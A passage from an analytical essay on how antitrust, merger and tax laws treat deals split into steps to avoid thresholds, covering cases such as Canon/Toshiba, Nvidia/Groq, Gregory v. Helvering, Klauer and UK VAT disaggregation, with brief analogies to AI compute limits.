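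The FTC argued that the bank had been the investor's agent all along. In April 1988 the Justice Department brought cases against two companies, Wickes and First City Financial, and against Donald Trump, who agreed to pay $750,000. The investors wanted secrecy, perhaps more than they feared an antitrust review. That motive would not help them under the staff's later test, because they got the secrecy by not filing.

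Beazer, a British construction company, used a more elaborate arrangement to buy Koppers, an American chemical and construction company. In September and October 1987 it bought Koppers shares worth $14.8 million, just under the $15 million threshold. It also formed a partnership with two financial institutions. No partner had as much as 50 per cent, so nobody controlled the partnership, and its holdings did not count as Beazer's. Because the partnership was new and had no regular balance sheet, it was also too small to meet the size-of-person test. It then bought more than $15 million of Koppers shares without filing.

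Beazer did file before making a public offer for Koppers, which it completed in June 1988. The partnership's shares later passed to the three partners, and in January 1989 Beazer acquired the two institutions' shares under put-call agreements it had already negotiated. The government sued in 1992, arguing that Beazer had formed the partnership as a device to avoid filing, and Beazer agreed to pay $760,000.

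A control test based only on a fixed percentage would have missed this scheme, because three partners can each stay below 50 per cent and still agree on who will eventually own everything. The agreement to transfer the shares connected the partnership's purchases to Beazer, so investigators needed the contracts as well as the list of owners.

### Canon and Toshiba

The best-documented case concerns a delayed filing. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint for Civil Penalties for Failure to Comply*, Toshiba revealed in July 2015 that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To repair its finances, it wanted to sell its medical equipment subsidiary and record the proceeds by 31 March 2016. Canon was willing to buy the subsidiary, but the companies did not have time to file and obtain merger clearance by then.

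They divided the ownership of the subsidiary instead. Toshiba created a small number of voting shares, one non-voting share, and options that could later become nearly 135 million ordinary shares. A new holding company bought the voting shares for $900. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options. Neither purchase required a filing on its own. In December 2016, after filing and receiving clearance, Canon exercised the options and took control.

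Formally, the holding company owned the subsidiary from March to December, but it was going to give up its shares for a fixed sum, whatever happened to the business. The agencies therefore argued that the holding company had nothing to gain or lose, and that Canon, which carried the risk, had become the real owner in March. The FTC's staff wrote that a court could not effectively have stopped the merger if the review had found it unlawful, because Toshiba, which had already been paid, was no longer involved.

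The staff accepted that Toshiba's wish for quick payment might have been legitimate, but the deal still failed their test because Canon could pay early only if the companies filed late. In June 2019 Canon and Toshiba settled for $2.5 million each and agreed to set up compliance programmes (FTC, 2019). The combined penalties were less than a thousandth of the purchase price, which may not deter a seller in Toshiba's position.

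The FTC raised the same objection in November 2025, this time before the deal went ahead. Pfizer had agreed to buy Metsera, which was developing obesity drugs, when a competitor, Novo Nordisk, offered more, up to $9.1 billion. According to White & Case's *Superior Until It Was Not*, Novo would have paid about $6.5 billion of this on signing, without waiting for antitrust clearance, and received non-voting shares amounting to half of the company. The rest would have followed later.

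The FTC wrote to the companies' lawyers that firms "cannot evade HSR review by disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps". BioPharma Dive reported that the agency was concerned the structure would pass significant rights, benefits and risks to Novo before any review. Novo replied that the structure complied with the law, according to TipRanks' *Novo Nordisk tells STAT Metsera deal structure consistent with antitrust laws*. Pfizer eventually bought Metsera, so no court had to decide the question. The defendants in the earlier cases all settled, so there was no contested judgment on the agencies' reading of the rule in those cases either.

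### Structures that remain lawful

Pricing a deal just below the threshold is the simplest lawful way to avoid filing. HSF Kramer argues that several less obvious plans should also be safe. In one, a buyer signs a single contract for a large block of shares and completes it in two stages. It takes shares up to the threshold immediately, then files. It receives the remaining shares only after the agencies clear the purchase and, unlike Canon, doesn't pay for them until then.

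The firm also considers a new company in which two investors hold 49 per cent each and an unrelated third party holds 2 per cent. Nobody controls the company, and it does not meet the size-of-person test because it has no balance sheet, so it could buy a medium-sized business without filing. The firm thinks this is lawful, even if the investors chose 49 per cent to avoid filing, as long as the third party really keeps its share. The agencies would have a case if the investors had agreed to take over the 2 per cent later.

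Much therefore depends on whether the arrangement is meant to last. Beazer's partnership and Canon's holding company were both temporary, and contracts made in advance brought the pieces together under one buyer. Someone who actually keeps the smaller or looser arrangement has a good answer to the charge of avoidance. The 49 per cent investors make a real sacrifice by giving up the certainty of control.

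A staff opinion from the FTC (2007) addresses a harder question, about deals that depend on one another. A lawyer wrote to the agency about a client, Company A, that wanted to buy three companies with different owners, B, C and D, at about the same time. B had been planning to buy C and D itself. Each of A's purchases was conditional on the other two. Each would cost less than the threshold, then $59.8 million, but the total would be higher. The lawyer said that A wanted separate guarantees from each company and had tax reasons for the structure, and that the filing rules had not influenced the choice. The lawyer asked whether the staff agreed that A did not have to file, and whether a single contract for all three purchases would change the answer.

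The staff's whole reply was "Agree."

The staff's one-word reply does not show which of the lawyer's reasons persuaded them. The business reasons may have mattered, since they bear on the client's purpose. But the lawyer's argument about the single contract relied on the three separate ultimate parents and the size of each purchase, and the staff still agreed. The most natural reading is that purchases from unrelated sellers are not added together under the ordinary rules, even if none will happen without the others. The opinion is informal and does not bind the FTC, and a client that had chosen three purchases to avoid a filing might have received a different answer.

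### Nvidia and Groq

The current dispute over Rule 801.90 concerns a deal that Nvidia announced with Groq in December 2025. Nvidia dominates the market for chips used to train AI models, and Groq designs chips for running models after training. Most accounts value the deal at $20 billion, though Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, its president and most of its engineers. It did not buy Groq, and nobody filed under the HSR Act.

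The FTC's premerger office has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the Act, whatever its price, so buying one does not require a filing. Nor does hiring people. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had already made similar deals with AI start-ups. Three US senators listed those deals in a letter urging the agencies to investigate (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026).

In another letter, addressed to Nvidia's chief executive, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that the company had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name". Other companies may still license Groq's designs, but the licence is worth less to them now that the people who would have improved those designs work for Nvidia. The senators quoted Rule 801.90 and asked whether Nvidia had structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to the Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried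 by Warren, Blumenthal*, Nvidia answered that it "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and independent business".

HSF Kramer defends deals of this kind by contrasting them with the earlier cases. Nvidia did not use a secret agent, as the investors of 1988 did. It did not pay early for something it would receive after a review, and no later step will transfer Groq to it. Groq still runs a cloud service and can license its technology to others. HSF Kramer accepts that such deals may harm competition, and that the agencies can challenge them under ordinary merger law without relying on Rule 801.90.

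The comparison is accurate, but it rests on a handful of settlements, and the firm says that other factors could matter. The second half of the rule is harder for the government to meet. Even if investigators find emails showing that Nvidia chose a licence to escape review, they must still identify a reportable deal underneath. If neither the licence nor the job offers count, adding them together does not produce one. The government would have to argue that the two together amounted to buying Groq's business. Its case would be better if the licence were non-exclusive only in name. HSF Kramer gives the example of a licensor that dissolves after granting a licence.

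According to Reuters, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid scrutiny. The department might seek fines but would probably not try to undo the deal. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, expects the case to be difficult to prove, because the test in antitrust law is generally whether control changes, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. Two former Groq stockholders have sued the company's directors, claiming that they handed over Groq's technology and engineers without a stockholder vote (Law360, *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*).

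The FTC could avoid the argument about motive by changing which transactions companies must report. In 2013 it amended its rules to require companies to report certain pharmaceutical licences that it had previously regarded as non-exclusive. An aggregation rule adds up only what the legislator has chosen to measure, so a compute limit that counts only pre-training would leave out compute used in later training.

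### The European Union's two-year window and interdependence test

The European Union relies less on motive. Its 2004 Merger Regulation bases notification on the companies' turnover, not the price of the deal. Under the main test, companies must notify a deal if their combined worldwide turnover is above €5 billion and at least two of them each have turnover of more than €250 million within the EU. When a company sells only part of its business, the turnover of that part counts, so a seller could divide a large business into parts that each fall below €250 million.

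Article 5(2) treats two or more such deals between the same buyer and seller within two years as a single deal, arising on the date of the last one. Suppose a large company buys a business with an EU turnover of €150 million in March 2025, and another with €120 million from the same seller in November 2026. Their combined turnover is €270 million, so the second purchase can make both notifiable under the main test. The European Commission, which reviews large mergers, does not have to prove that the parties planned to split the purchase, or even that the two businesses are connected.

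The window is about four times the 180 days in the US rule on assets. A buyer can still wait until it has passed, and it does not cover purchases from different sellers.

For those cases the EU has a relatedness test, which its courts set out in *Cementbouw v Commission*. Several transactions form one merger if they are interdependent, meaning the parties would not have carried out one without the others, and if they result in control of a business. Two companies, Haniel and Cementbouw, had gained joint control of CVK, a Dutch organisation of brick producers, through two groups of transactions. In one, the producers came under CVK's control. In the other, Haniel and Cementbouw bought out a third shareholder. Cementbouw argued that these were separate deals and that the Commission had no power to review them as a single merger. The EU's Court of First Instance disagreed in 2006, and the Court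 of Justice dismissed Cementbouw's appeal in 2007.

Both this test and the FTC staff's "but for" test depend on what the parties would otherwise have done. Under the US test, officials consider whether the parties would have chosen the same form if there had been no filing duty. Under the EU test, which resembles one that US tax courts apply to planned steps, they consider whether the parties would have gone ahead with one deal if the other had fallen through. The EU question is often easier to answer from documents, because companies tend to write such conditions into their contracts. The three conditional purchases in the 2007 staff opinion would be strong evidence of interdependence.

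In June 2019, the Commission also fined Canon over its purchase from Toshiba. The €28 million fine was more than five times what the two companies together paid in the United States. The Commission treated the holding company's purchase and Canon's later use of its options as parts of a single merger, which Canon had begun to carry out before giving notice of it. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2022. Because the Merger Regulation allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, the Commission did not need to prove that Canon had set out to evade review.

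## Tax law: treating planned steps as one transaction

Under the step-transaction doctrine, US tax courts may treat a series of formally separate steps as one transaction for tax purposes. Like EU courts in merger cases, they ask whether the steps are interdependent. Judges developed the doctrine case by case, and it has no fixed period or amount that decides when steps belong together.

Grossberg (2018), in *Attacking Tax Shelters*, gives an example of how much a person's taxable gain can depend on whether two steps are treated as one. George owns property that cost him $10 and is now worth $100. He transfers it to a new company in return for 100 shares, and ten days later he sells 40 of them for $40. The transfer is tax-free if George controls the company afterwards, meaning he holds at least 80 per cent of it. If the two steps are separate, he meets that condition and pays tax only on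 the sale. The 40 shares account for $4 of his original cost, so his taxable gain is $36. If the steps form one plan, he ends up with only 60 per cent, the transfer is taxable, and his taxable gain is $90.

George wants to stay above a threshold, while a bank customer who splits cash wants to stay below one. In both cases the outcome depends on whether an official looks at each step or at the whole. The IRS usually invokes the doctrine, but taxpayers sometimes do so when they would owe less tax on a single transaction than on several.

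### From *Gregory* to *Clark*

The doctrine goes back to *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, a company that held shares in Monitor Securities. If United Mortgage had given her the Monitor shares, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Shareholders did not owe that tax on stock they received in a corporate reorganization, so United Mortgage formed a new subsidiary, transferred the Monitor shares to it and gave Gregory the subsidiary's stock. She then dissolved the subsidiary and took the Monitor shares.

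The plan followed the wording of the statute, but the Supreme Court ruled against her. The justices accepted, as Holmes had five years earlier, that a wish to avoid tax does not make a lawful act unlawful. But they held that the plan was not a reorganization, because the new subsidiary served no business purpose. Hobbet points out in *The Step Transaction Doctrine and Its Effect on Corporate Transactions* that the Court in effect combined four steps into one distribution of shares, although its opinion does not mention a step-transaction doctrine.

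*Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.*, decided ten years later, concerned a husband and wife who owned a company whose only asset was an apartment building. Acting for the company, they reached an oral agreement to sell the building. The company's lawyer then realised that the company would owe a large tax on the sale, so the company transferred the building to the couple, who sold it to the same buyers. They deducted from the price the $1,000 that the buyers had already paid the company. The Supreme Court held that the company was taxable as the seller.

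In *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989), treating the steps as one transaction helped the taxpayer. Donald Clark gave up his company in a merger in return for shares in the buyer and $3.25 million in cash. The IRS wanted to tax the cash as a dividend, as though Clark's own company had paid it before the merger. The Supreme Court held that the payment was part of the merger and treated it as a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate. It wrote that courts may not consider the related steps of an integrated transaction independently of the whole.

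That principle leaves open how closely related the steps must be. Courts use three tests to decide.

### Binding commitment

Under the binding commitment test, a court treats two steps as one transaction only if someone was already legally bound to take the second step when the first happened. The leading case is *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Pacific Telephone and Telegraph had moved part of its business into a new company and offered that company's shares to its own shareholders, a little over half in 1961 and the rest in 1963. According to Hobbet, Pacific had planned from the start to distribute all the shares, but the date of the second offer was uncertain and Pacific had no obligation to make it.

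The shareholders wanted the two offers to count as one distribution, which could have been tax-free. The Supreme Court refused because income tax is an annual tax, and without a commitment to make the second offer, the tax on the first would have had to wait for events that might never happen.

This test is the most predictable of the three, because it is usually clear whether a contract requires the next step. It is also the easiest to defeat, because a planner can avoid signing anything that requires the later steps. One court wrote that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only steps that the parties were bound to take. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) reports that courts seldom apply the test, and that some have limited it to cases where a substantial time passed between the steps.

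### Mutual interdependence

Under the mutual interdependence test, a court asks whether the legal relations created by one step would have been "fruitless" without the others. The court does not need a contract linking the steps or proof of what the taxpayer was thinking.

In *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948), investors put assets into a new company in return for its shares. They later gave some of the shares to an underwriter as its fee for selling stock to the public. As with George, the first step was tax-free only if the investors controlled the company immediately afterwards. The company argued that the public sale was part of the same plan, because a taxable transfer would have increased its later deductions. The Tax Court treated the steps as separate. The investors had planned the public sale when they set up the company, but the transfer would have served a purpose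 even without it.

The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Security Industrial Insurance Co. v. United States* (1983). Security grew by buying rival insurers. Its controlling shareholder had a holding company borrow money and buy all the shares of a rival for cash. The holding company then liquidated the rival, and Security took over the rival's policies and assets. Security claimed that the last stage was a tax-free reorganization. But the holding company could not have repaid its loan without the payments Security had promised for the policies, so the purchase made no sense without the later steps. The judges treated the whole series as a purchase of assets for cash.

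Hobbet sees a problem with calling this test objective. A step can be fruitful or fruitless only in relation to some purpose, and a court has to choose between the purpose of the step and that of the whole plan. A taxpayer who can give a separate business reason for each step therefore has a good chance of having the steps taxed separately. In a 1967 case, a company gave a subsidiary the right to some oil revenue, and the subsidiary borrowed against it and used the loan to buy the parent company's preferred stock. The Tax Court found an independent business reason for each step, though Hobbet thought its reasoning unpersuasive. In a case the next year, a man had formed a company one day and sold it his business assets the next. The court treated these steps as one transaction because he offered only one reason, which applied to the entire plan.

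### End result

Under the end result test, a court joins steps that the parties intended from the outset as parts of a single transaction leading to a particular result. This is the test that looks at intent, but the relevant intent is to reach that result. The rules on cash deposits and Rule 801.90 look instead for an intent to avoid the rule. Under the end result test, a wish to pay less tax is neither necessary nor enough for a court to join the steps.

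*King Enterprises v. United States* (1969) is the case usually cited. King was one of eleven shareholders in Tenco. In September 1959, the shareholders agreed to sell Tenco to Minute Maid for about $5.5 million in cash and notes and $5.8 million in Minute Maid stock. In December, Minute Maid's directors approved merging Tenco into the company, and the merger followed the next spring. King argued that the sale and the merger were one tax-free reorganization. The government replied that nobody had been bound to carry out the merger.

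King won. No witness had testified that Tenco's shareholders knew about the merger when they sold, but the judges thought the merger came too soon after the sale to be an afterthought. Critics object that a seller's tax should not depend on what the buyer does later if the seller neither knew nor should have known of it. The court's reasoning helped King, but the IRS could use it against other sellers. According to Grossberg, the government also lost twice on this deal, because King postponed its tax by treating the deal as a reorganization, while Minute Maid successfully treated it as a taxable purchase, which raised the value it could use for its own tax.

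*McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982) concerned McDonald's takeover of restaurants from a group of franchise owners with whom it had quarrelled. The owners wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares so that it could use an accounting method it preferred. In the April 1973 merger, the owners accepted 361,235 shares that they could not yet sell to the public, along with a right to have them registered for sale. They sold nearly all of them that autumn. The Seventh Circuit held that the merger and the later sale met all three tests and were one purchase for cash. The owners had insisted throughout on being able to sell the shares, and the judges were sure that they would not have agreed to the merger otherwise.

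Another set of McDonald's franchise owners, the Penrods, also exchanged their restaurants for shares and sold most of the shares within a year. In *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), the Tax Court found that they had not intended to sell when they made the exchange, so it treated the exchange and the sale as separate steps. The transactions in the two cases were similar, so the outcome depended on what the judges believed about the owners' plans.

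Plans are hardest to prove when the same people control every party, because they can rely on one another without writing anything down. The True family of Wyoming controlled a ranching partnership and two oil businesses. One oil business bought ranch land and swapped it for the other's oil and gas leases. The land then passed through the family to the ranching partnership. The swap let the first business claim deductions on leases that the other had already written off in full. In *True v. United States* (1999), the family admitted that it had always intended the land to go to the ranching partnership, and the Tenth Circuit treated the steps as one transaction. The family had a business reason for using the first oil business, which had more cash available, but the court held that such a reason does not by itself prevent steps from being combined.

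### Disagreement over which test to use

In *Penrod*, the Tax Court acknowledged that there was no universally accepted test. The Tenth Circuit said in *True* that meeting any one of the three tests is enough. Judges also disagree about which test is the most far-reaching. The *Penrod* judges said it was the end result test, while another Tax Court judge said in a 2011 case that it was the interdependence test. Some courts and scholars would let the IRS use any of the tests but allow taxpayers only the binding commitment test. King would have lost under that restriction.

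Judges also blur the tests. In the McDonald's case, the Seventh Circuit found a binding commitment even though the owners had no duty to sell. It reasoned that they would lose their registration rights if they did not use them, which made a prompt sale extremely likely. Wood complains in *Step Transaction Missteps* that hybrid tests emerge and that courts sometimes announce entirely new tests.

The time between steps is a poor guide to whether courts will treat them as one transaction. Grossberg reports that courts have joined events five years apart and declined to join others within 30 minutes of each other. A counting window shorter than five years would separate the first events and join the second.

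### The Taos land sales

*William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a 2010 Tax Court opinion reprinted by GiftLaw, shows how the three tests apply to one set of facts. The Klauer family's manufacturing company in Iowa owned 2,581 acres overlooking the Rio Grande near Taos, New Mexico. The Trust for Public Land, a conservation charity, wanted to buy the land and pass it to the federal government. The Trust would not commit to buying all of it because it depended mainly on money that Congress decided each year whether to grant.

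In January 2001 the two sides signed an agreement that divided the land into three parcels and gave the Trust an option on each, meaning the right but not the duty to buy it at a stated price. The Trust could stop after any parcel but could not skip one, because it gained the options on the second and third only by buying the parcel before. The prices were $4 million, $5 million and $5.5 million. They reflected what the Trust hoped to get from Congress, and both sides believed the land was worth more.

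The money came in irregular amounts. Two Native American tribes paid for some of the land in order to exchange it for federal land that mattered to them. The parties therefore subdivided the second and third parcels, and the three planned sales became six:

| Sale | Date | Price ($ million) | Appraised value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parcel | March 2001 | 4.000 | 6.782 |
| Second parcel, part A | September 2001 | 1.687 | 1.687 |
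| Second parcel, part B | December 2001 | 1.890 | 1.890 |
| Second parcel, part C | March 2002 | 4.500 | 5.721 |
| Third parcel, part A | May 2002 | 1.310 | 1.310 |
| Third parcel, part B | March 2003 | 1.613 | 3.060 |
| Total | | 15.000 | 20.450 |

Someone who sells property to a charity for less than its value may deduct the difference as a gift. If the six sales were counted separately, three of them included gifts, which totaled $5.45 million. The IRS argued that the company had really made one sale of all the land in January 2001. Both sides accepted that the land was worth $15 million then, the amount the Trust eventually paid, so a single sale would have included no gift.

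Judge Chiechi rejected the argument under each test. The binding commitment test was not met because the company had to sell if the Trust exercised an option, but the Trust never had to exercise one. The end result test was not met because the two sides had no understanding, written or unwritten, that the Trust would buy everything. The company had insisted that the first parcel lie on the outer edge of the property, so that it would keep the interior if the Trust stopped buying. The interdependence test was not met because buying some of the land would still have served a purpose without the rest.

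The IRS did have evidence for its view. Both sides hoped to complete the whole sale, and they amended the agreement four times to keep it going. In February 2002 they set a total price of $15 million for all the land. But they had only hoped to complete the sale, not arranged it in advance, and the Trust really might have run out of money. A developer that pays for one training run, and decides on the next only after it has seen the results and raised more funds, could make a similar argument under any of the three tests. That argument would be much weaker if the developer already had the money and a schedule for all the runs.

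### Real steps and cheaper routes

A court that combines steps may not invent new ones. In *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988), Esmark wanted to dispose of its oil subsidiary. Mobil bought more than half of Esmark's shares from the public, then traded them to Esmark for the subsidiary. The IRS wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold the subsidiary to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares. The Tax Court refused because this would have meant adding steps that never took place. The actual steps also had lasting economic effects, and the court held that an overall plan does not by itself justify applying the step transaction doctrine.

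In a later case, the Tax Court required the IRS to offer an alternative account that explained all of a transaction's results. It is less clear whether the IRS may also reorder the steps. The Tax Adviser describes courts as reluctant to allow reordering, but the Supreme Court came close to reordering the steps itself in *Court Holding*, where it in effect placed the sale of the building before the transfer to the couple.

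Taxpayers may also choose whichever of two real routes to the same result carries the lower tax, at least if both take the same number of steps. They are then taxed on the route they actually took, even if the other would have incurred less tax. Grossberg cites a 1975 IRS ruling about a parent company that merged one of its two subsidiaries into the other, which produced a taxable gain. The IRS respected the merger as the parent had arranged it, while noting that a merger in the opposite direction would have avoided the gain.

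The form of the steps can still affect how a deal is taxed after they have been joined, even though the doctrine puts substance above form. The Tax Adviser's *Characterizing multistep transactions* (2020) compares two IRS rulings in which a parent company acquired a target through a temporary subsidiary and then absorbed it, with the same economic outcome. In one, the target merged into the parent, and the IRS treated the whole series as a tax-free reorganization. In the other, the target liquidated into the parent, and the IRS treated the acquisition as a taxable purchase.

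### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

The most important recent rulings concern a related rule, the economic substance doctrine, which Congress wrote into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where that doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if, apart from its federal income tax effects, it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and has a substantial purpose. Courts often use the two doctrines together, because they must decide which steps make up a transaction before they can judge its substance, but the doctrines are not interchangeable. Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Holds That Court of Federal Claims Conflated the Step Transaction* describes a 2023 appeal, *GSS Holdings*, in which the judges faulted a lower court for mixing them. The judges set aside the lower court's decision, according to Tax Notes' *Federal Circuit Vacates Decision in Loss Deduction Dispute*.

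A central question in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) was which steps to examine. Liberty Global, a US telecommunications company, had found a gap in the 2017 tax law. Over four days in December 2018, it carried out a four-step plan called "Project Soy". The first three steps created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper at a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth, Liberty Global sold its interest in the subsidiary to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. It used the paper earnings to claim a deduction that cancelled the gain.

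The company admitted that the first three steps had no substantial purpose except tax, and that it would probably not have taken them without the fourth. It argued that they were still safe because they were ordinary acts, such as organising a company or choosing its legal form. The judges ruled against it, two to one, on 21 April 2026. The majority examined the plan as a whole because the statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. It reasoned that if ordinary steps could protect the plan that contained them, advisers would soon put some into every scheme.

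Judge Eid dissented, writing that Congress had limited the doctrine to transactions to which it is "relevant" and that the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. The Tax Court had taken a position closer to hers five months earlier. All its judges agreed in *Patel v. Commissioner* that a court must decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two-part test, according to Neumann, Vo and colleagues in *U.S. Tax Court Holds That 7701(o) Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*. The accounting firm EY (2026) noted that *Patel* directly conflicted with the trial court's ruling against Liberty Global. Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court economic substance doctrine* criticises the appeal ruling for giving little useful guidance.

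In *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner*, a case about a large deduction from dealings among related parties, the IRS relied on a written anti-abuse rule for partnerships instead of the step-transaction doctrine (U.S. Tax Court, 2026). According to Grant Thornton's *Tax Court sides with IRS in related-party basis shifting case*, the court disallowed most of the deduction in February 2026 and found that the transactions lacked economic substance. The decisions in *Otay*, *Patel* and *Liberty Global* did not change the three step-transaction tests.

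### Predictability and deterrence

Scholars mainly criticise the tests for being unpredictable. Grossberg argues that a taxpayer cannot know in advance which test a court will use, or what it will infer about the taxpayer's intentions, and proposes replacing the three tests with two objective ones.

For unrelated parties, a court would ask whether a reasonable outsider would conclude from their documents and conduct that both sides meant the steps to form one transaction. Strong evidence would include a second contract that makes sense only if the first has already been carried out, or a history of similar deals in which the second step always followed the first. Leaving the obligation out of the contract, which can be enough to avoid the test in *Gordon*, would not be enough to avoid this one.

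Related parties may leave no such evidence, so Grossberg would apply a test of economic reality to their deals. A court would ask whether unrelated businesses under similar constraints would have used similar steps. The same test would apply to some deals in which one side pays little or no tax, since that side has no reason to resist the form the other prefers.

The proposal would make private motives less important, but courts would still have to guess. Grossberg objects to the interdependence test partly because judges and juries are badly placed to imagine what a reasonable business would do, yet the economic reality test also requires them to imagine this. Grossberg accepts this for related parties because they can easily create companies and payments that exist only on paper.

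Others defend some uncertainty. If planners know exactly where the line is, they can design a transaction that stops just short of it. Joshua Rosenberg, who wanted to replace the tests with an inquiry into tax avoidance, argued that unpredictability could deter abusive schemes. Rachelle Holmes has argued that detailed rules leave gaps in a complex tax system, and that broad principles can close them but make the law less certain. A 2010 congressional report, which the Tenth Circuit quoted in *Liberty Global*, says that legislators cannot foresee every transaction people might devise.

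Grossberg replies that vague standards also endanger people whose transactions are now beyond reproach. This is the weak point in the argument from deterrence, because an aggressive planner may be more willing to take a risk than a cautious company with an ordinary deal. Vagueness would then discourage the ordinary deal instead of the aggressive one. How serious this problem is depends on how unpredictable the courts are. Joshua Blank and Nancy Staudt studied every Supreme Court case since 1909 in which the government alleged a corporate tax sham, and found that the decisions followed predictable patterns. Five factors explained most of them, including the use of several steps and the lack of a business purpose other than avoiding tax. But their evidence comes from the few disputes that reached the Supreme Court, and a company planning a deal needs to know what the IRS and a trial judge will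 do.

The Treasury has sometimes taken a middle course, presuming in its regulations that certain events belong to the same plan if they happen within a stated period. Taxpayers then know which dates will trigger the presumption, and officials can still look at the facts.

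## Construction contracts and small businesses: tax thresholds with written adding-up rules

The step-transaction tests leave judges to decide which steps belong together. Some other tax rules set this out in writing, including a treaty rule on building sites and the United Kingdom's rule on small businesses that split to avoid value added tax (VAT). Neither requires officials to prove a motive, although the UK rule did until 1997.

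### The twelve-month building site

Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as a branch or a factory. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a model treaty that many governments use as a template. Under the model, a building site is a permanent establishment only if it lasts more than twelve months.

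A corporate group can stay below that threshold by dividing the contract. For example, one subsidiary might put up the frame in eight months, and another might fit out the building in the next seven. The work takes fifteen months, but neither subsidiary is on site for more than twelve.

Article 14 of the OECD's multilateral convention, which amends many two-country treaties at once, addresses this practice by adding together the time of related companies if four conditions hold. It keeps whatever period a treaty already sets.

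The companies must work at the same site or project. A group that builds a hospital in one city and a bridge in another has two separate counts.

Their activities must also be connected. The article does not define "connected", so this condition leaves officials and companies the most room to disagree. Framing and fitting out one building are clearly connected, but a later repair under a new contract might not be.

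The companies must be "closely related", which means that one controls the other or the same persons control both. Officials decide this from all the facts, but a stake of more than 50 per cent is always enough. In a case like Beazer's partnership, an official applying this definition could look beyond the partners' percentages to how they made decisions.

Finally, a 30-day minimum applies differently to the company under examination and to its affiliates. The company's own visits are added together, so five visits of 20 days total 100 days and pass the minimum. An affiliate's visit counts only if it lasts more than 30 days by itself, so the same five visits by an affiliate would add nothing.

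Suppose that A, B and C belong to one group and do connected work on one site at different times, under a treaty with a twelve-month threshold:

| Company | Its own time | Time added from affiliates | Total | Permanent establishment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 months | 7 months from B | 15 months | Yes |
| B | 7 months | 8 months from A | 15 months | Yes |
| C | 20 days | None, because its own time is too short | 20 days | No |

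C's 20 days make no difference here, but they could in a closer case. If B had stayed for only three and a half months, A and B would have a total of eleven and a half months. C's work would bring the total to more than twelve, but the article doesn't count it, so none of the three would have a permanent establishment. The rule leaves this gap so that companies and officials do not have to trace every short visit by an affiliate. AI legislators face a similar choice about whether to count small amounts of fine-tuning.

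The article adds up only time. It does not merge A and B into one taxpayer or make either liable for the other's tax.

### The purpose test behind Article 14

A group could try to exploit the minimum size by using many companies for 30 days each. The convention has a broader rule for such cases, the principal purpose test. It generally denies a treaty benefit if obtaining it was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement, unless granting the benefit would fit the aims of the treaty.

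The OECD thought the purpose test could address contract splitting on its own. According to the convention's explanatory statement (copy published by the Dutch senate, Eerste Kamer 2017), the OECD drafted the counting rule for treaties without the purpose test and for countries that wanted to address splitting explicitly. It therefore made Article 14 optional. Countries can reject the whole article, or only its application to the exploration and extraction of natural resources.

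The Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Signatories of the Convention to Implement Measures to Prevent BEPS (MLI)* (2026) lists 105 jurisdictions that had signed the convention by 6 May 2026. That number overstates the reach of Article 14, because a country that refuses the article keeps it out of all its treaties that the convention would otherwise amend. The OECD's *Signatories and Parties to the Multilateral Convention* (2025) does not total the refusals, since each country files its own list of reservations.

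Officials in a country that has refused Article 14 may have to argue about why a group used two subsidiaries. The article lets officials rely on site records and ownership instead, though they may still have to argue about whether the work was connected.

### How the UK dropped its intent test

A UK business must register for VAT once its taxable turnover passes a threshold. It then charges VAT on all its taxable sales, not only those above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is £90,000 and a pub takes £120,000 a year. If one company runs the bar and takes £70,000, while another runs the kitchen and takes £50,000, neither has to register.

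To deal with this, Parliament gave the tax authority the power in 1986 to issue a "direction" that treated several persons as one taxable person. The original conditions appear in *Customs and Excise and Value Added Tax* (1991), a later official text of that part of the 1986 Finance Act. Officials had to be satisfied that the separate activities were properly parts of one business, that the business as a whole was above the threshold, and that avoiding registration was "the main reason or one of the main reasons" for the arrangement.

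This intent test was fairly favorable to the UK tax authority, now HMRC, since avoidance did not have to be the only reason for a separation, or even the main one. The test still failed, according to HMRC's *Statement of Practice 4 (1983)*, which keeps its old date but explains the later law. HMRC says businesses could give reasons that looked legitimate but were secondary to the real one, and that avoidance remained widespread. It gives no figures and has an interest in wider powers, but US investigators had the same difficulty with cash deposits.

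For directions made on or after 19 March 1997, Parliament removed the condition about reasons. Since then, officials have had to show that a separation is artificial and results in an avoidance of VAT. To decide whether it is artificial, they must consider how closely "financial, economic and organisational links" bind the parties. HMRC's *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*, an internal manual, tells staff they do not have to prove an intention to avoid VAT.

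Motive still has some relevance, because the word "artificial" suggests that somebody contrived the separation. HMRC describes its target as "a contrived device set up to circumvent the normal VAT registration rules". Proof of a plan to avoid VAT would therefore help HMRC's case, but HMRC can succeed without it.

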